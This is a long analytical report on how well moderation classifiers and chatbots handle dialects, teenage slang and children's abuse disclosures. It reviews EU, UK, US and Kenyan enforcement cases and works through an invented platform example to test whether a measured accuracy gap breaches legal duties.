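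General-purpose safety tools miss many of the risks that specialists see in young people's conversations. In *YouthSafe*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested such tools on 2,921 short exchanges between young people and chatbots, 1,852 of them risky. They then trained a classifier, also called YouthSafe, on similar exchanges. The last column of the table is calculated from the published recall and precision and the number of safe exchanges.

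| Tool | Recall | Precision | Safe exchanges wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation API | 4.6% | 91.4% | 1% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8.3% | 92.2% | 1% |
| Perspective | 23.0% | 69.7% | 17% |
| WildGuard | 44.0% | 88.8% | 10% |
| Aegis | 66.3% | 83.5% | 23% |
| YouthSafe | 88.7% | 88.0% | 21% |

YouthSafe is a version of Aegis with further training, so comparing the two gives the best estimate of what youth-specific training adds. Recall rose by 22 points without an increase in false positives, but YouthSafe still flagged about a fifth of the safe exchanges. Its precision looks high because nearly two-thirds of the test exchanges were risky. If only 5% had been risky, about 18% of its flags would have been correct.

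The comparison puts some of the other tools at a disadvantage because the risks include poor advice and emotional dependence on a chatbot, which the OpenAI and Perspective tools were never meant to detect. The test may also overstate YouthSafe's performance. Language models wrote nearly three-quarters of the test exchanges, using the same process that produced much of the training data, and the real ones came from only 15 young people. The paper also describes the training data as including all the synthetic exchanges, even those in the test. Its totals suggest that this is an error in the text, but a platform should check before relying on the 88.7%. The results also don't separate slang from plain English.

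Saha, Yu and Wang (2026), in *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)*, reviewed 100 studies of young people and AI. For most risks, researchers had only proposed safeguards. They had built few and evaluated fewer, and the evaluations often measured technical performance rather than whether the safeguards reduced harm to young people. The review also mentions a 2025 test in which the best existing moderation system missed about one in three risky interactions. This appears to be the Aegis result in the table rather than a second finding.

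How age-appropriate chatbots' behaviour is also varies between languages. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (Arif, Borah and Mihalcea, 2026) presents KIDBench, a test made up of 500 questions that children aged 7 to 11 might ask a chatbot. GPT-5.5 translated the questions from English into Mandarin, Hindi and Urdu, and another language model scored 13 models' answers from 1 to 5 on qualities such as safety, emotional support and suitability for the child's age. Scores in Urdu were significantly lower than in English, Mandarin and Hindi, while scores in Hindi did not differ significantly from those in English. Smaller models had the most trouble with Urdu, and several stronger ones scored at least as well in Urdu as in English.

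A good English score is therefore not enough to show that a model is safe for children who write in Urdu, especially if a company chose a small model to save money. But KIDBench tests how chatbots answer, not how they classify posts, and translated questions contain little local slang.

In English, telling the models that they were answering a child aged 7 to 11 raised their scores by 1.67 points on average. Giving a moderation classifier the age on a user's account might similarly help, but it might also make the classifier exaggerate risks, as the models in the Chinese study did.

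### When a child discloses abuse

*Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (Egal and Taskin, 2026) describes a child who asks a chatbot for help with her volcano homework. She mentions in passing that her arm has been sore since the previous evening and that her mother's boyfriend loses his temper when she makes mistakes. The researchers examined 17 safety taxonomies, the lists of harms that classifiers look for and safety tests measure, to see whether any had a category for such a disclosure.

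The taxonomies contained 174 categories, including those behind YouthSafe. Thirty were too loosely defined to code. Of the other 144 categories, 104 concerned what a model says, 25 concerned what a user intends, and 15 concerned the user's own situation or the effect on the user. None covered a child disclosing that another person is hurting them.

The researchers also sent five invented disclosures to six chatbots in August 2026. None of the 30 replies asked the kind of open, non-leading question that specialists in interviewing children recommend. But all six recognised the harm when a child reported a friend's abuse and asked how to keep it secret. Five disclosures are too few to estimate how often chatbots fail.

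Better slang recognition would not solve this problem, because every word in the volcano example is ordinary English. A classifier could interpret the message correctly and still have no suitable label for it. The nearest label is usually for child abuse as prohibited content, and systems usually respond to that label by blocking the message or refusing to answer, which would silence the child. Adding a category would not be enough either, because children often complain about their parents and a sensitive classifier would raise many false alarms. Notifying a parent could also alert the abuser.

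The study is about chatbots and doesn't show how social media platforms handle such posts. A platform may have its own category for them, or moderators trained to refer them to child-protection staff. But several of the taxonomies belong to tools, including Perspective and OpenAI's moderation tool, that a platform could also use on posts. A platform that relied on one of these alone would have the same gap.

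## What regulators and courts have enforced

No regulator or court appears to have held a platform liable because its moderation was less accurate for one linguistic community than for others, so anyone bringing that complaint now would have to argue from cases on other issues. The closest cases concern whether a platform had enough people who could read a particular language, and none has yet established a breach. Regulators have had more success against poor moderation in general, but most of their penalties have been for failures that are easy to prove, such as having no age check.

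### Whether a platform can read the language

In spring 2024, a transparency report by X showed that the company had cut its moderators by almost 20% since October 2023 and reduced the number of EU languages they covered from 11 to 7. The European Commission then requested details and internal documents about the cuts (*Commission requests information from X on decreasing content moderation resources*). Euronews (2024) reported that X had dropped its moderators for Bulgarian, Croatian, Latvian and Polish. A representative of X responded that the company had hired more people to disrupt threats and that automated tools were more effective than human staff.

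That could be a good answer under Article 35 of the Digital Services Act, which lets a platform choose its own measures. But X would have to show that its tools work in Latvian, and its later accuracy figures covered only seven of the 24 official EU languages.

The Commission made the request as part of formal proceedings it had opened in December 2023, partly about X's risk management and moderation. It fined X two years later, but on other grounds, and it has published no finding on the languages X dropped. The episode is good evidence that the Commission considers language coverage relevant to a platform's duties, but it does not establish that dropping a language breaches them. It also shows how a disclosure duty can lead to questions about a process duty, since the Commission learned of the cuts from figures that X had to publish.

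One other EU case explicitly mentions language. In December 2024, shortly after Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election, the Commission opened proceedings against TikTok over election risks. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on election risks*, the Commission is investigating whether TikTok diligently mitigated the risks from "specific regional and linguistic aspects of national elections". Failure to do so would breach Articles 34(1), 34(2) and 35(1).

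A complainant can cite this to show that the Commission thinks neglecting linguistic aspects can break the law. But the case is mainly about political advertising and coordinated manipulation of TikTok's recommendations, so a final decision might barely discuss language. The case was still open more than a year later, according to Romania Insider's *European Commission still investigating TikTok's interference in Romania's cancelled 2024 elections* (2026), and there seems to have been no finding since. Two Romanian members of the European Parliament called the slow reaction a danger to democracy.

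A French court went further than the Commission, though only on disclosure. Several anti-racism and anti-homophobia groups had reported hateful tweets to Twitter (now X) and found that it removed few of them. They asked the court for evidence before suing, which French procedure allows. In July 2021 the Paris court ordered Twitter to hand over documents on its resources against hate speech, including the number, location, nationality and language of the people who handled reports from France. The appeal court upheld the order in January 2022. The Digital Services Act now makes very large platforms publish some of this information for official EU languages. An order like the French one could still help speakers of Moroccan Arabic, because a court can order disclosure about any language relevant to the dispute, official or not.

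### The Ethiopian and Rohingya claims

The lawsuit closest to a claim about unequal moderation is in Kenya. In autumn 2021, during the war in northern Ethiopia, Facebook posts attacked Meareg Amare, a Tigrayan chemistry professor, and gave details that helped people find him. Gunmen killed him outside his home that November. His son Abrham says he reported the posts repeatedly and Facebook failed to remove them in time. In December 2022, Abrham sued Meta in Nairobi, where a contractor then moderated posts from much of the region. The other petitioners were Fisseha Tekle, a human rights researcher who had also received abuse, and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan constitutional rights group.

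They allege that Facebook's algorithms promoted hatred and that Meta employed too few moderators for Ethiopian languages. They also compare Ethiopia with the United States, where Meta took emergency steps after the January 2021 attack on the Capitol. They want similar steps, more moderators and a compensation fund of about $1.6 billion. Meta has said that it employs people with local expertise and is developing its ability to detect harmful posts in Amharic, Oromo, Somali and Tigrinya.

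Kenyan law is unusually well suited to claims that a platform discriminates by moderating some languages less well than others. Article 27 of the constitution prohibits direct and indirect discrimination on grounds that include language, and it binds private persons as well as the state. The EU Charter also lists language, but it is doubtful that this part of the Charter binds platforms directly. A Kenyan court could therefore decide whether a company's weaker moderation in Tigrinya is language discrimination.

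The main obstacle so far has been jurisdiction. Meta argued that Kenyan courts could not hear a case against a company that is not registered there, and the High Court rejected the argument in April 2025. That ruling let the case go ahead but did not decide whether Meta's moderation was unlawful. The petitioners will also have to prove that better moderation would have removed the posts soon enough to make a difference. Negligence claims in England face the same causation problem.

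Rohingya refugees from Myanmar brought a similar complaint in California in December 2021. They sought at least $150 billion for Facebook's alleged part in the violence that drove more than 700,000 people out of the country from August 2017. They claimed negligence and a defective product, and alleged, among other things, that Facebook had too few people who understood Burmese. Reuters found in 2018 that Facebook had only two Burmese speakers reviewing problem posts in early 2015. After an assessment it commissioned from BSR, Facebook accepted in 2018 that it had not done enough.

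Facebook's moderation in Burmese left up harmful content and removed harmless content. The word *kalar* can be a slur for Muslims and people of South Asian descent, but it also forms part of harmless words, including one for a kind of pea. Facebook acknowledged in 2017 that it had trouble removing the slur without also removing the harmless words.

The claimants expected Meta to invoke Section 230, the US law that protects platforms from most claims over users' posts, and asked the court to apply Burmese law if Meta did. The federal trial court dismissed the case because the claimants had waited more than four years to sue, and California allows only two for a personal injury. The court did not decide whether Meta's moderation in Burmese was negligent, so the dismissal sets no precedent on that question. The claimants appealed, and anyone citing the case should check the result. For other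 communities, the lesson is to take legal advice as soon as the harm happens, even though the best evidence of a platform's failures may take years to emerge.

### Whether the platform knows how well its moderation works

By July 2026 the Commission had issued three fines under the Digital Services Act, and *EU turns to online marketplaces after record AliExpress fine* (Jahangir, 2026) lists them with their amounts. None concerns a language. Two are about online shops, but the most recent bears directly on moderation.

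| Company | Fine | Main subject | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| X (December 2025) | €120 million | Misleading "blue checkmark", advertising records, researchers' access to data | Action plan approved; X is challenging the fine in court |
| Temu (May 2026) | €200 million | Risks from illegal products | Action plan accepted |
| AliExpress (July 2026) | €550 million | Risks from illegal, unsafe and counterfeit products | AliExpress plans to appeal |

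The European Commission's *Commission fines AliExpress €550 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced that the company had neither diligently assessed nor properly mitigated these risks. Two details matter for a language claim. CDE Almería, a Spanish centre that publishes EU documents, reports in *La Comisión multa a AliExpress con 550 millones de euros* that AliExpress had not adequately assessed whether it had enough staff to review suspicious listings, and that it had overestimated how well its system detected and removed illegal ones.

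Both findings apply easily to a dialect. Suppose a social media platform tells the Commission that its software catches 90% of hateful posts, but it has tested the software only in English and German. If the software catches 40% of hateful posts in Moroccan Arabic, the platform has overestimated how well it works for speakers of that dialect. The platform has also not assessed whether it has enough reviewers who read the dialect if it never counted them. The complainant would not have to prove that 40% is below a legal minimum.

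*AliExpress* indicates how careful an assessment has to be, and Article 34 says that it has to cover linguistic aspects. Together they answer a platform that could argue its system is not overrated because it works well overall, although AliExpress itself did not have to defend an average that hid a weak result for one group. This answer still depends on a decision that may not survive an appeal. The company calls the fine disproportionate, and *AliExpress hit with record EU fine* (Oelofse, 2026) reports that the company plans to challenge it.

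The law firm Lewis Silkin's *European Commission fines AliExpress a record €550 million* (2026) concludes that platforms must be able to show, with robust evidence and meaningful metrics, that they assessed risks properly and took effective measures. Temu's action plan after its own fine supports that reading. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026) reports that Temu will, among five measures, analyse the risks specific to its own platform, examine the limits of its moderation, and use "reliable metrics" to measure whether its steps reduce the risk. In preliminary findings of July 2025, the Commission had criticised Temu for relying on general industry information. By analogy, a social media platform should not rely on a published benchmark when it could test its classifier on its own users' posts.

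In preliminary findings of October 2025, the Commission also objected that Facebook and Instagram users who appealed could not explain why a decision was wrong or attach evidence, according to ANCOM, Romania's communications regulator. It thought Meta's forms for reporting illegal content confused or discouraged people. This may be the most useful EU case for speakers of a dialect, because a reviewer who doesn't know the word "finna" will probably confirm the classifier's mistake unless the writer can say what it means. A teenager who reports "let him cook" under a humiliating video also needs to be able to explain the phrase. Meta has the right to reply before the Commission makes any decision.

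### X's commitments to Ofcom

In the UK, the most important action on moderation at a large platform is an agreement. Ofcom began a programme in December 2025 to check how the biggest social media companies deal with illegal hate and terrorist content that people report to them. On 15 May 2026 Ofcom (2026) accepted public commitments from X for its UK users:

- X will review reports of such content within 24 hours on average, measured over three months.
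- It will review at least 85% of them within 48 hours.
- It will withhold accounts in the UK if someone reports them for illegal terrorist content and X finds that a banned terrorist organisation runs them.
- It will consult experts about its reporting system, because some organisations did not know whether X had received or acted on their reports.
- It will send Ofcom performance data every quarter for a year.

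None of these targets concerns accuracy or language, and a platform could meet both time limits while neglecting one community. Here is an invented quarter:

| Language of the reported post | Reports | Average review time | Reviewed within 48 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 9,200 | 15 hours | 100% |
| Arabic | 800 | 120 hours | 0% |
| All reports | 10,000 | 23.4 hours | 92% |

The platform passes even though every Arabic report waits five days. A reviewer who wrongly rejects an Arabic threat after ten minutes because he cannot read it even lowers the average response time.

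The first results show that meeting speed targets does not ensure accurate moderation. X met its targets for the first quarter, as The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports, but Ofcom remained concerned about how effectively it was removing illegal content. Ofcom will keep discussing X's moderation results with the company, according to Telecompaper's *Ofcom updates on X content monitoring and Grok investigation*. It could ask for the same data by language in those discussions.

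The published commitments include no penalty for missing a target. In the EU, by contrast, the Commission can make a platform's commitments binding under Article 71 of the Digital Services Act, as it did with TikTok's promises on advertising transparency.

Ofcom has separately been investigating X under the Online Safety Act since January 2026, over sexualised images that people made with Grok, an AI chatbot on the platform. In October it narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content and on reports and complaints, according to Digital Policy Alert's timeline (2026). A decision could become the first UK ruling on how well a major platform's moderation has to work, though the case began with images and the decision may not address language.

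Two of Ofcom's methods are worth copying. Before X made its commitments, Ofcom reviewed evidence from outside groups such as Tell MAMA, which records anti-Muslim hatred, and the Community Security Trust, which protects Jewish communities. An organisation of Somali speakers could similarly submit a sample of reported threats. For the Grok investigation, Ofcom announced a "behavioural audit", in which its researchers used their own accounts and devices. A similar audit could compare the outcomes of matched reports in English and Somali.

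### The suicide forum

The fullest UK decision on the moderation duties concerns a suicide discussion forum that was hardly moderated. Ofcom fined its provider £950,000 on 13 May 2026. Press reports have linked the forum to more than 130 deaths in the UK. Ofcom (2026) found detailed guides to suicide methods there, some of which had been up for years, and the provider had pinned or reposted many of them.

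Ofcom's *Investigation into an online suicide discussion forum* (2025) sets out breaches of several duties that a complaint about language would also rely on. The provider had not carried out a suitable and sufficient risk assessment (section 9). It had not used proportionate measures to keep people from encountering priority illegal content, or taken such content down swiftly (section 10). Its complaints procedure was not easy to access and use (section 21). An English-only complaints form might breach the same duty.

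Breaches of these sections do lead to fines. Ofcom also treated the missing risk assessment as a separate breach, which supports the argument that a provider can break section 9 by never considering a dialect. But this case is very different from one about a gap in accuracy, because the provider knew about the illegal posts and promoted them, and Ofcom called its breaches deliberate. A large platform that misses threats in Punjabi has at least tried to moderate, and would say its assessment was imperfect but sufficient.

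The remedy also gives little guidance on accuracy or languages. Ofcom told the provider to adopt the measures its Code recommends for every service, or suitable alternatives. These measures include having a moderation function that can take illegal content down swiftly. Ofcom did not order measures C4 (accuracy targets) and C6 (languages), which apply only to large services and those with several serious risks. It has therefore not yet had to explain in a published penalty what a good accuracy target is, or how many speakers of a language a provider needs for moderation.

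### One mistaken restriction in Amsterdam

A user may have more success challenging a single error. In October 2023 Danny Mekić, a Dutch technology researcher, shared a post on X that criticised the Commission's campaign for a law against child sexual abuse material. X's software apparently misclassified the post as connected with child abuse, and X made his account harder to find without properly telling him. Mekić sued, and the Amsterdam District Court ruled in his favour twice in July 2024.

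In one case, the court held that X had broken its contract with the user, a paying subscriber. It found that a clause letting X restrict its service at will was unfair to consumers. X had also breached Article 17 of the Digital Services Act by not giving him adequate reasons, and Article 12 because its contact point for users did not work properly. In the other case, the court held that X had violated the GDPR. He used his account professionally, so reducing its reach affected him significantly and the rules on automated decisions applied. X had not properly answered his request for information about the restriction.

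The user's language was not at issue in *Mekić*, but the error resembles many that dialect speakers suffer, since the software reacted to alarming words without accounting for how the writer used them. Mekić did not need to show that X makes this mistake more often with some people than with others. A Moroccan Arabic speaker whose account X hid for the same reason could rely on the same provisions without presenting error rates or a comparison group. That case would be much easier to make than the one in *Newman v. Google*, where the creators had to show that YouTube treated them differently because of race.

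The limited remedy makes it hard to improve moderation through cases like Mekić's. The court awarded him $1.87 for the part of his subscription that X had failed to provide, and it did not order X to test or retrain anything. The rulings come from a court of first instance and do not bind courts elsewhere. Someone without a paid subscription or a professional use for the account would have a weaker claim. Many small cases might persuade a company to improve, but each speaker would have to discover the restriction, as Mekić did, and then go to court.

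### Age checks and unanswered letters

Most of Ofcom's penalties involve no judgement about the quality of moderation. In September 2026 it fined a pornography provider £700,000 for having no age checks and another £30,000 for ignoring a legally binding request for information (Ofcom, 2026). In July it had fined the operator of another site £630,000 over age verification (McGrady, 2026, *Ofcom Fines Operator of Fapello.com £630,000 for AV 'Failings'*).

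Cases about missing age checks or unanswered letters appeal to regulators because the breach is easy to prove. To prove that moderation works less well in one dialect than another, Ofcom would need a full audit, and it would then have to argue about what is proportionate.

Griffiths (2026), Ofcom's online safety director, reports in *Online Safety Act*, a letter of 6 October to a House of Lords committee, that Ofcom had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers, worth over £7 million. Only two providers had paid, a total of £135,000, or less than 2%. Ofcom had mostly pursued small, risky services based abroad, some structured to avoid enforcement. Ofcom cannot ask a court to block a service solely for not paying a fine.

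This is weak evidence of how a large platform would respond. Griffiths expects bigger companies to pay more readily, and they usually have assets in the UK that Ofcom can pursue. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, so a large company could be fined far more than a forum. Ofcom has only begun to test large companies. In October 2026 it opened its first formal investigation into Meta under the Act, over Meta's risk assessment for an Instagram feature called Instants. If Ofcom finds that Meta assessed the feature badly, the decision should help anyone who argues that a platform replaced its classifiers without assessing the effect on each language.

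### What Ofcom may ask for

The duty to answer information requests may prove more useful to linguistic communities than any of the fines. Section 100 of the Online Safety Act lets Ofcom demand any information it needs for its online safety work. In February 2026 Ofcom sent notices under that section to Meta, TikTok and X, asking for figures on user numbers, moderation and internal appeals by UK users. The Straits Times' *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against British watchdog over online safety* (2026) reports that these figures included how many posts each company had removed or made less visible, and how many users had seen harmful content. X called the request the most burdensome it had received from any regulator and said complying would cost millions of pounds.

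The three companies went to the High Court and lost on 30 October. They argued, among other things, that the Act already has a separate system of narrower transparency reports, and that Ofcom was using section 100 to get around that system's limits. According to the Administrative Court Blog's *Information notices under the Online Safety Act* (2026), the court agreed that a public body may not use a general power to avoid the safeguards on a more specific one. But it found that the two systems serve different purposes. Transparency reports exist to publish information, whereas Ofcom wanted these figures for its own use.

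The companies also claimed that Ofcom had long since decided to build a database and then looked for a legal reason. The court accepted that Ofcom may have wanted the data for some time, but found that this did not make the decision unlawful, because Ofcom had consulted the companies and kept an open mind. The court also rejected the complaint that the requests were disproportionate.

After this ruling, Ofcom could probably ask a platform for its classifier's error rates in Punjabi, or on posts with teenage slang. The request would have to be proportionate and connected with Ofcom's functions, such as checking a risk assessment. Ofcom would also learn if the company had never measured those rates.

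The people affected might never see the answer because, as the court noted, Ofcom may not lawfully be able to publish what it receives. An advocacy group could therefore persuade Ofcom to ask the right question and still have to rely on Ofcom to act on the reply. The EU approach, by contrast, supports scrutiny that doesn't depend on a regulator. One of the grounds for X's €120 million fine was that researchers could not get proper access to the public data they need to examine a platform independently. According to ANCOM, X had 90 working days to submit an action plan on this and on its advertising records. MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026) reports that the Commission approved a plan in July. X is challenging the fine with the support of the US government, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*. If X wins,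 researchers' access could become less secure.

### American verdicts on harm to minors

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had been negligent in designing their services. It awarded $6 million, half of it in punitive damages, to K.G.M., a young woman who said that compulsive use since childhood had damaged her mental health. TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial. The day before the verdict, a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million in a children's safety case brought under a consumer protection law, not for negligence.

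In the Los Angeles case, K.G.M.'s lawyers got past Section 230 by basing their case on features such as endless scrolling and notifications, and the judge told jurors not to hold the companies responsible for what other users had posted. Google said it would appeal, so higher courts may still decide that even liability for these features goes too far.

The verdict helps young people who can blame a feature for their harm much more than those who blame a classifier, because K.G.M. succeeded by keeping the meaning of posts out of her case. A girl whose feed filled with coded posts about starvation could not easily do the same, because her claim would depend on what those posts meant.

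European regulators can also act on design, and Section 230 does not constrain them. Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the EU told TikTok to change its "For You" feed because of a "rabbit hole effect". If a feed shows a teenager fewer posts of one kind in a row, she will also see fewer of the harmful posts that a classifier misses. Such changes can therefore reduce the damage from poor moderation of slang, although they do not help a teenager whose harmless jokes are removed.

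### Dispute bodies and the Oversight Board

People in the EU can take a moderation decision to a certified dispute body without going to court. Appeals Centre Europe, which is based in Dublin and began work in late 2024, is one of the largest. In its first transparency report, from September 2025, it said it had made more than 1,500 decisions, over three-quarters of them against the platform.

The Centre's reversal total includes default decisions, in which it finds for the user because the platform did not supply the disputed post, so the total is a poor measure of moderation mistakes. Suppose a body decides 100 disputes, 50 of them by default, and reverses the platform's decision in 27 of the 50 where it can read the post. Its overall reversal rate is 77%, but its rate for posts it has examined is 54%. If platforms were slower to hand over posts in Maltese than in German, moderation in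 Maltese would look worse even if the original decisions were equally good. A complainant should therefore use the latest figures, leave out the defaults, and compare languages only where each has enough examined posts.

Even then, the figures cover only people who knew about the Centre and used it. A dispute body also cannot force a platform to follow its decision, and it needs certification for only one official EU language. A Moroccan Arabic speaker should ask whether anyone there reads the dialect before submitting a dispute. If someone does, a reasoned decision by a person who understood the post would be useful evidence in a later complaint to a regulator.

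The Oversight Board has examined a dialect problem more closely than any court has, but its decisions do not bind regulators or judges. Meta has promised to carry out the Board's decisions on individual posts, but the Board's recommendations do not bind Meta.

In June 2022, Meta's Oversight Board decided a case about an Instagram account on queer life in Arab countries. The account had posted pictures of Arabic words that people use to insult effeminate men, including *zamel*, which is common in the Maghreb, and the caption said the post was meant to reclaim them. Meta removed the post as hate speech, restored it when the user appealed, removed it again after another report, and then restored it a second time. The Board found that the post had never broken the rules, because Meta allows slurs when people use them about themselves in an empowering way or to discuss them.

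The Board was concerned that reviewers could repeatedly make such an obvious mistake, and that Meta gave its Arabic-speaking moderators their internal instructions in English. It recommended translating those instructions into Modern Standard Arabic. It also asked Meta to explain how it draws up its slur lists for different markets, including how it accounts for a word's meaning in different countries. A complainant could raise the same points as questions about a platform's risk assessment. The Board published them four years ago, so a platform that still has no answer would find it hard to claim it had no warning.

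## How to decide whether a measured gap breaches a duty

Most of the duties depend on what a company knew and did, so the same gap in error rates can be unlawful on one platform and lawful on another. In an invented example, a social media platform has 10 million monthly users in the UK, 60 million in the EU and 100 million in the US. Its rules ban bullying, and it relies on a classifier to find bullying posts. The classifier misses 20% of these posts in standard speech and 50% in one other variety. It wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless posts in both.

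UK users write 8 million posts a month, 400,000 of them in that variety. One post in 100 is bullying, so each month the classifier misses 2,000 of the variety's 4,000 bullying posts. The other facts are:

- Fourteen months ago, the platform's engineers found the gap in an internal test and told their managers.
- The platform's risk assessments since then state that the classifier catches "almost 80%" of bullying, and do not mention the variety.
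- Its only accuracy target is 99% correct decisions, which it meets.
- Reviewers and training data that would cut the misses to 20% in the UK would cost £900,000 a year.
- The platform has done nothing about the gap.

An advocacy group has since confirmed the 50% figure with a sound test of its own.

### Six questions about a dialect

Suppose first that the variety is Moroccan Arabic.

**Which law applies?** Under the Online Safety Act, bullying of adults matters only if it amounts to an offence, such as harassment or a threat. If a quarter of the 2,000 posts missed each month meet that test, the illegal content duties cover 500 of them. The children's duties also cover lawful bullying, but only where children are likely to come across it. A complainant should sort the missed posts this way before writing to Ofcom, because the platform will otherwise reply that most of them are legal. The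 Equality Act also applies if the gap follows ethnic origin. In the EU, Articles 34 and 35 of the Digital Services Act are broader, since the systemic risks they cover include serious harm to mental wellbeing.

In the US, the closest equivalent is African-American English. No federal law requires the platform to catch bullying, Section 230 blocks most claims over posts it left up, and Section 1981 requires proof of intent. The other five questions therefore make little difference in the US.

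**Did the platform know, or should it have known?** The platform knew about the gap because its engineers had tested for it. Without that test, a complainant could still argue that the platform should have known, because UK and EU law both require it to look for risks. Published tests showing that classifiers do worse in Moroccan Arabic would support that argument. An indirect discrimination claim in Britain does not depend on whether the platform knew.

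**Did the risk assessment mention the group?** This is the platform's weakest point. The "almost 80%" figure is true overall, because the classifier catches 78.5% of all bullying, but managers knew it was far too high for Moroccan Arabic. It is hard to see how an assessment that omits a known weakness is "suitable and sufficient" or diligently covers linguistic aspects. Ofcom had already found many providers' accounts of their moderation too thin and planned to audit moderation more closely in 2026, according to WiredGov's *Ofcom publishes first post-OSA assessment of the tech sector*.

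**Did it set and check targets?** It did, but the target is nearly worthless. Since 99% of posts are harmless, a classifier that flagged nothing would also be right 99% of the time. Ofcom wrote in *Volume 2 Service design and user choice* that providers should be able to justify their targets and show why they are reasonable, which this platform could not easily do.

Two other common measures would not have revealed the problem either. Some companies track appeals, but the author of a bullying post that stays up has no reason to appeal. Others measure how many views go to harmful posts. Ofcom notes that these figures are less relevant to harassment of a particular person. The same is true of bullying, because a post with only 40 views can still make a girl miserable for a week.

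**What would a fix cost?** For £900,000, the platform would catch 14,400 more bullying posts a year (1,200 a month), at £62.50 each. A company of this size can afford that. It could also start with something cheaper, such as sending reports about posts in Moroccan Arabic to people who read it. The children's rights charity 5Rights Foundation would give the cost even less weight. Its *Holes not fixed* criticises Ofcom for putting business costs ahead of victims, and argues that proportionality should reflect how severe and likely the harm is.

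**What did it do after learning of the gap?** The company did nothing for fourteen months, which makes its answer to every other question worse. Had it tried a remedy and failed, it could at least have argued that the remedy was reasonable. In *Online Safety in 2025* (2025), Ofcom told providers to move beyond initial compliance steps and deliver measurable improvements in 2026.

### The same gap in teenagers' slang

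If the variety were instead slang used by 13-to-17-year-olds, and every other fact stayed the same, the main UK duties would be those on children's safety. These cover humiliating posts that break no criminal law, so the complainant would no longer have to set aside three-quarters of the evidence. The platform must also assess the risk to each age group of children separately, and a single figure for users of all ages doesn't meet that requirement. But the teenagers could not claim age discrimination, and Ofcom's Codes don't treat slang as a language.

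Under the Protection of Children Code, not knowing about a gap is a poor excuse. According to Tech Policy Press' *Ofcom’s new consultation documents demonstrate the limits of social media regulation*, services should monitor how well their measures to protect children work and use the results in later risk assessments. A platform that did this properly would have had a good chance of finding the gap.

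The platform's best new argument is that slang changes too fast. Suppose the advocacy group's test contained 200 bullying posts in slang, of which the classifier missed 100. Seventy of the 200 used expressions less than three months old, and the classifier missed 60 of those. Excluding them leaves 130 posts in established slang, of which it missed 40, or 31%. The gap with standard speech then falls from 30 percentage points to 11, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 20 points if the standard speech figure is also based on 200 posts. A regulator might well accept that the platform could not have known the newest expressions. But the engineers' report is 14 months old, so anything they found then is no longer new.

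In the EU, Article 28 adds a duty to keep minors safe, and the Commission's guidelines recommend keeping moderation effective as online behaviour changes. In the US, neither children's bill would clearly cover this case even if it passed, because the duty in the Senate bill depends on a design feature and the duty in the House bill depends on severe threats.

The UK government plans to ban under-16s from social media, which would eventually leave 16- and 17-year-olds as the only teenagers in the UK case. The platform cannot use the plan as a reason to wait, because current obligations have not changed, as Griffiths wrote in a letter to providers, *Safety duties remain in force and Ofcom expects full compliance* (2026).

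### The answers

| | Dialect | Teenagers' slang | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK: risk assessment | Breach | Breach | Fairly high |
| UK: safety duties | Could go either way | Could go either way | Low |
| Britain: discrimination | Good claim, if ethnic figures support it | No age claim under 18 | Moderate for dialect, high for slang |
| EU: Articles 34 and 35 | Breach | Breach, and probably of Article 28 too | Fairly high |
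| US: federal law | No breach | No breach | Very high |

The safe harbour makes it uncertain whether the platform breached the UK safety duties. The platform set an accuracy target and can argue that it staffed its moderation for every language need identified in its risk assessment, so the flaw in that assessment helps it defend its moderation. Ofcom could reply that the Codes assume a proper assessment. That seems the better reading, but nobody has tested it.

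EU law has no such safe harbour, and Article 34 expressly mentions linguistic aspects. Confidence in the EU answer is still only fairly high, because the Commission has never decided a case on this point and AliExpress plans to appeal the closest precedent, a decision about overrating a moderation system. The American answer could change if the platform had specifically promised, for example, that it catches bullying equally well in every dialect.

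### Changing one fact at a time

Suppose a small platform has 30 staff, €6 million in turnover and 200,000 UK users, and its only serious risk is harassment. Articles 28, 34 and 35 no longer apply, so a breach of EU law becomes unlikely, though a breach of Article 14(4), on diligent enforcement, is still arguable. In the UK, the accuracy target in the Codes no longer applies, and a fix costing about a sixth of turnover would be disproportionate. But with perhaps 40 missed posts a month, a part-time reviewer might be enough. The company must still assess its risks, so leaving a known gap out of that assessment is probably still a breach.

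Campaigners dislike how much depends on a service's size. In 5Rights Foundation's *Enforcing the Online Safety Act for children* (2024), a coalition of children's organisations calls for high standards on all high-risk services, including small ones. Ofcom accepts that even setting targets could be a significant cost for a very small business. It estimates £8,000 to £16,000 for a simple system that measures accuracy from appeals alone, which would not detect bullying that moderation missed.

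**A gap that the platform has disclosed and is fixing.** Suppose instead that the large platform recorded the gap in its next risk assessment, published it, and hired reviewers within three months. The platform would no longer be in breach of its UK risk assessment duty, and would be unlikely to breach the UK safety duties while the work is making progress. The EU answer also changes, but only temporarily. If speakers of Moroccan Arabic still see as much bullying a year later, the platform will struggle to argue that its measures are effective.

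The platform has published some of the figures for each group that a claimant in a British discrimination case normally lacks. This makes it more likely that the platform would have to justify the gap, though its justification would be much better than that of a company that hid the gap.

Now suppose the classifier misses 20% of bullying in both varieties but wrongly flags 2% of harmless posts in the dialect, against 0.5% in standard speech. In the UK, that means 7,920 harmless dialect posts are flagged each month, compared with 1,980 at the standard rate. A breach of the Online Safety Act becomes unlikely, because the Act only requires the platform to have particular regard to freedom of expression. The main arguments become race discrimination and the fairness principle in data protection, but a 15-year-old whose slang has no link to her ethnicity can rely only on data protection. The EU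 answer hardly changes, since Article 34 treats the loss of free expression as a risk in its own right. The American answer stays the same, because Section 230 also protects mistaken removals.

### The dispute over fixed accuracy thresholds

A law could avoid most of these questions by setting a minimum detection rate. It might require every large platform to catch at least 80% of bullying in each major language, dialect and age group among its users. The hypothetical platform would then be in breach regardless of what it knew.

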